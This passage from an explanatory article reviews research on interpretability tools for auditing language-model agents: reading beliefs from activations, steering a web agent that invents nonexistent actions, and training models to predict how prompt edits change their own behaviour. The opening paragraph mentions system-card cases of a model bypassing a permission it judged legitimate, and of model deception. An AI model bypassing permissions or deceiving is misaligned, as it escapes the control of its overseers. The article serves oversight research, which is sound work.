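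System cards often claim that a model held a certain belief, for instance that bypassing a permission was legitimate. Detecting such a belief could be useful even if the tool that detects it can't predict the effect of an edit. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, the claim about the permission is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it seen the bypass as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They also note that investigators often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive.

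These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they aren't evidence that the tools work better on misconduct. Karvonen and colleagues find the result discouraging for cases that are harder to check, and recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. The same caution applies to Anthropic's translations of Mythos 5's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues also recommend separating what a tool reveals from what a reader could already learn from the transcript, which most system-card case studies don't do.

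The tools could still help researchers think of explanations to test, though this benefit may be small too. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only descriptions of four behaviours whose causes researchers had found with the natural-language autoencoder. The models named the cause the researchers had found among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

### A repair without an explanation

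In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of a real agent failure by reading and changing activations. Their agent, which used Qwen2.5-7B, worked on live websites and had to choose each action from a list. In 33% of its 2,071 actions, it chose something that was not on the list, often a search box that didn't exist.

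A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted these errors before the agent began to write, with an AUROC of 0.80. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier had found corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. This repair doesn't explain what in the context led the agent to invent a search box, and it lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

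Attempts to find the responsible parts of the model were less successful. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened or weakened selected components, and the best combination corrected only 8.9% of the errors. They found that the list of actions influenced the error but did not identify which property of the list mattered. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier and could recover it from its action history, so disrupting the list did not change its choice.

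### Models that predict their own responses

Karvonen and colleagues also used the CHIVE results to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. After a model answered a prompt, they asked it whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. They trained each model on about 37,000 to 40,000 such questions.

Both models became much better at predicting edits from new investigations, including ones based on prompts from an automated safety-testing tool. Their AUROC scores came within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training.

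The training also carried over to planted hints, although it had included none. In one test, users described a personal conflict and gave their own opinion about who was at fault. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model still predicted a change too rarely. It did so in only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer, and in none of the cases where it had not.

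These predictions don't seem to rely on special insight into the model's own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then trained both on data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. An earlier study of the same two models found an advantage for self-prediction, but only in the narrower setting of planted hints.

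When the models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong. The training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to explain, while the correct answers still describe the model as it was before training. An auditor who can run the agent should therefore test edits directly, and could use the predictions to decide which to try first.
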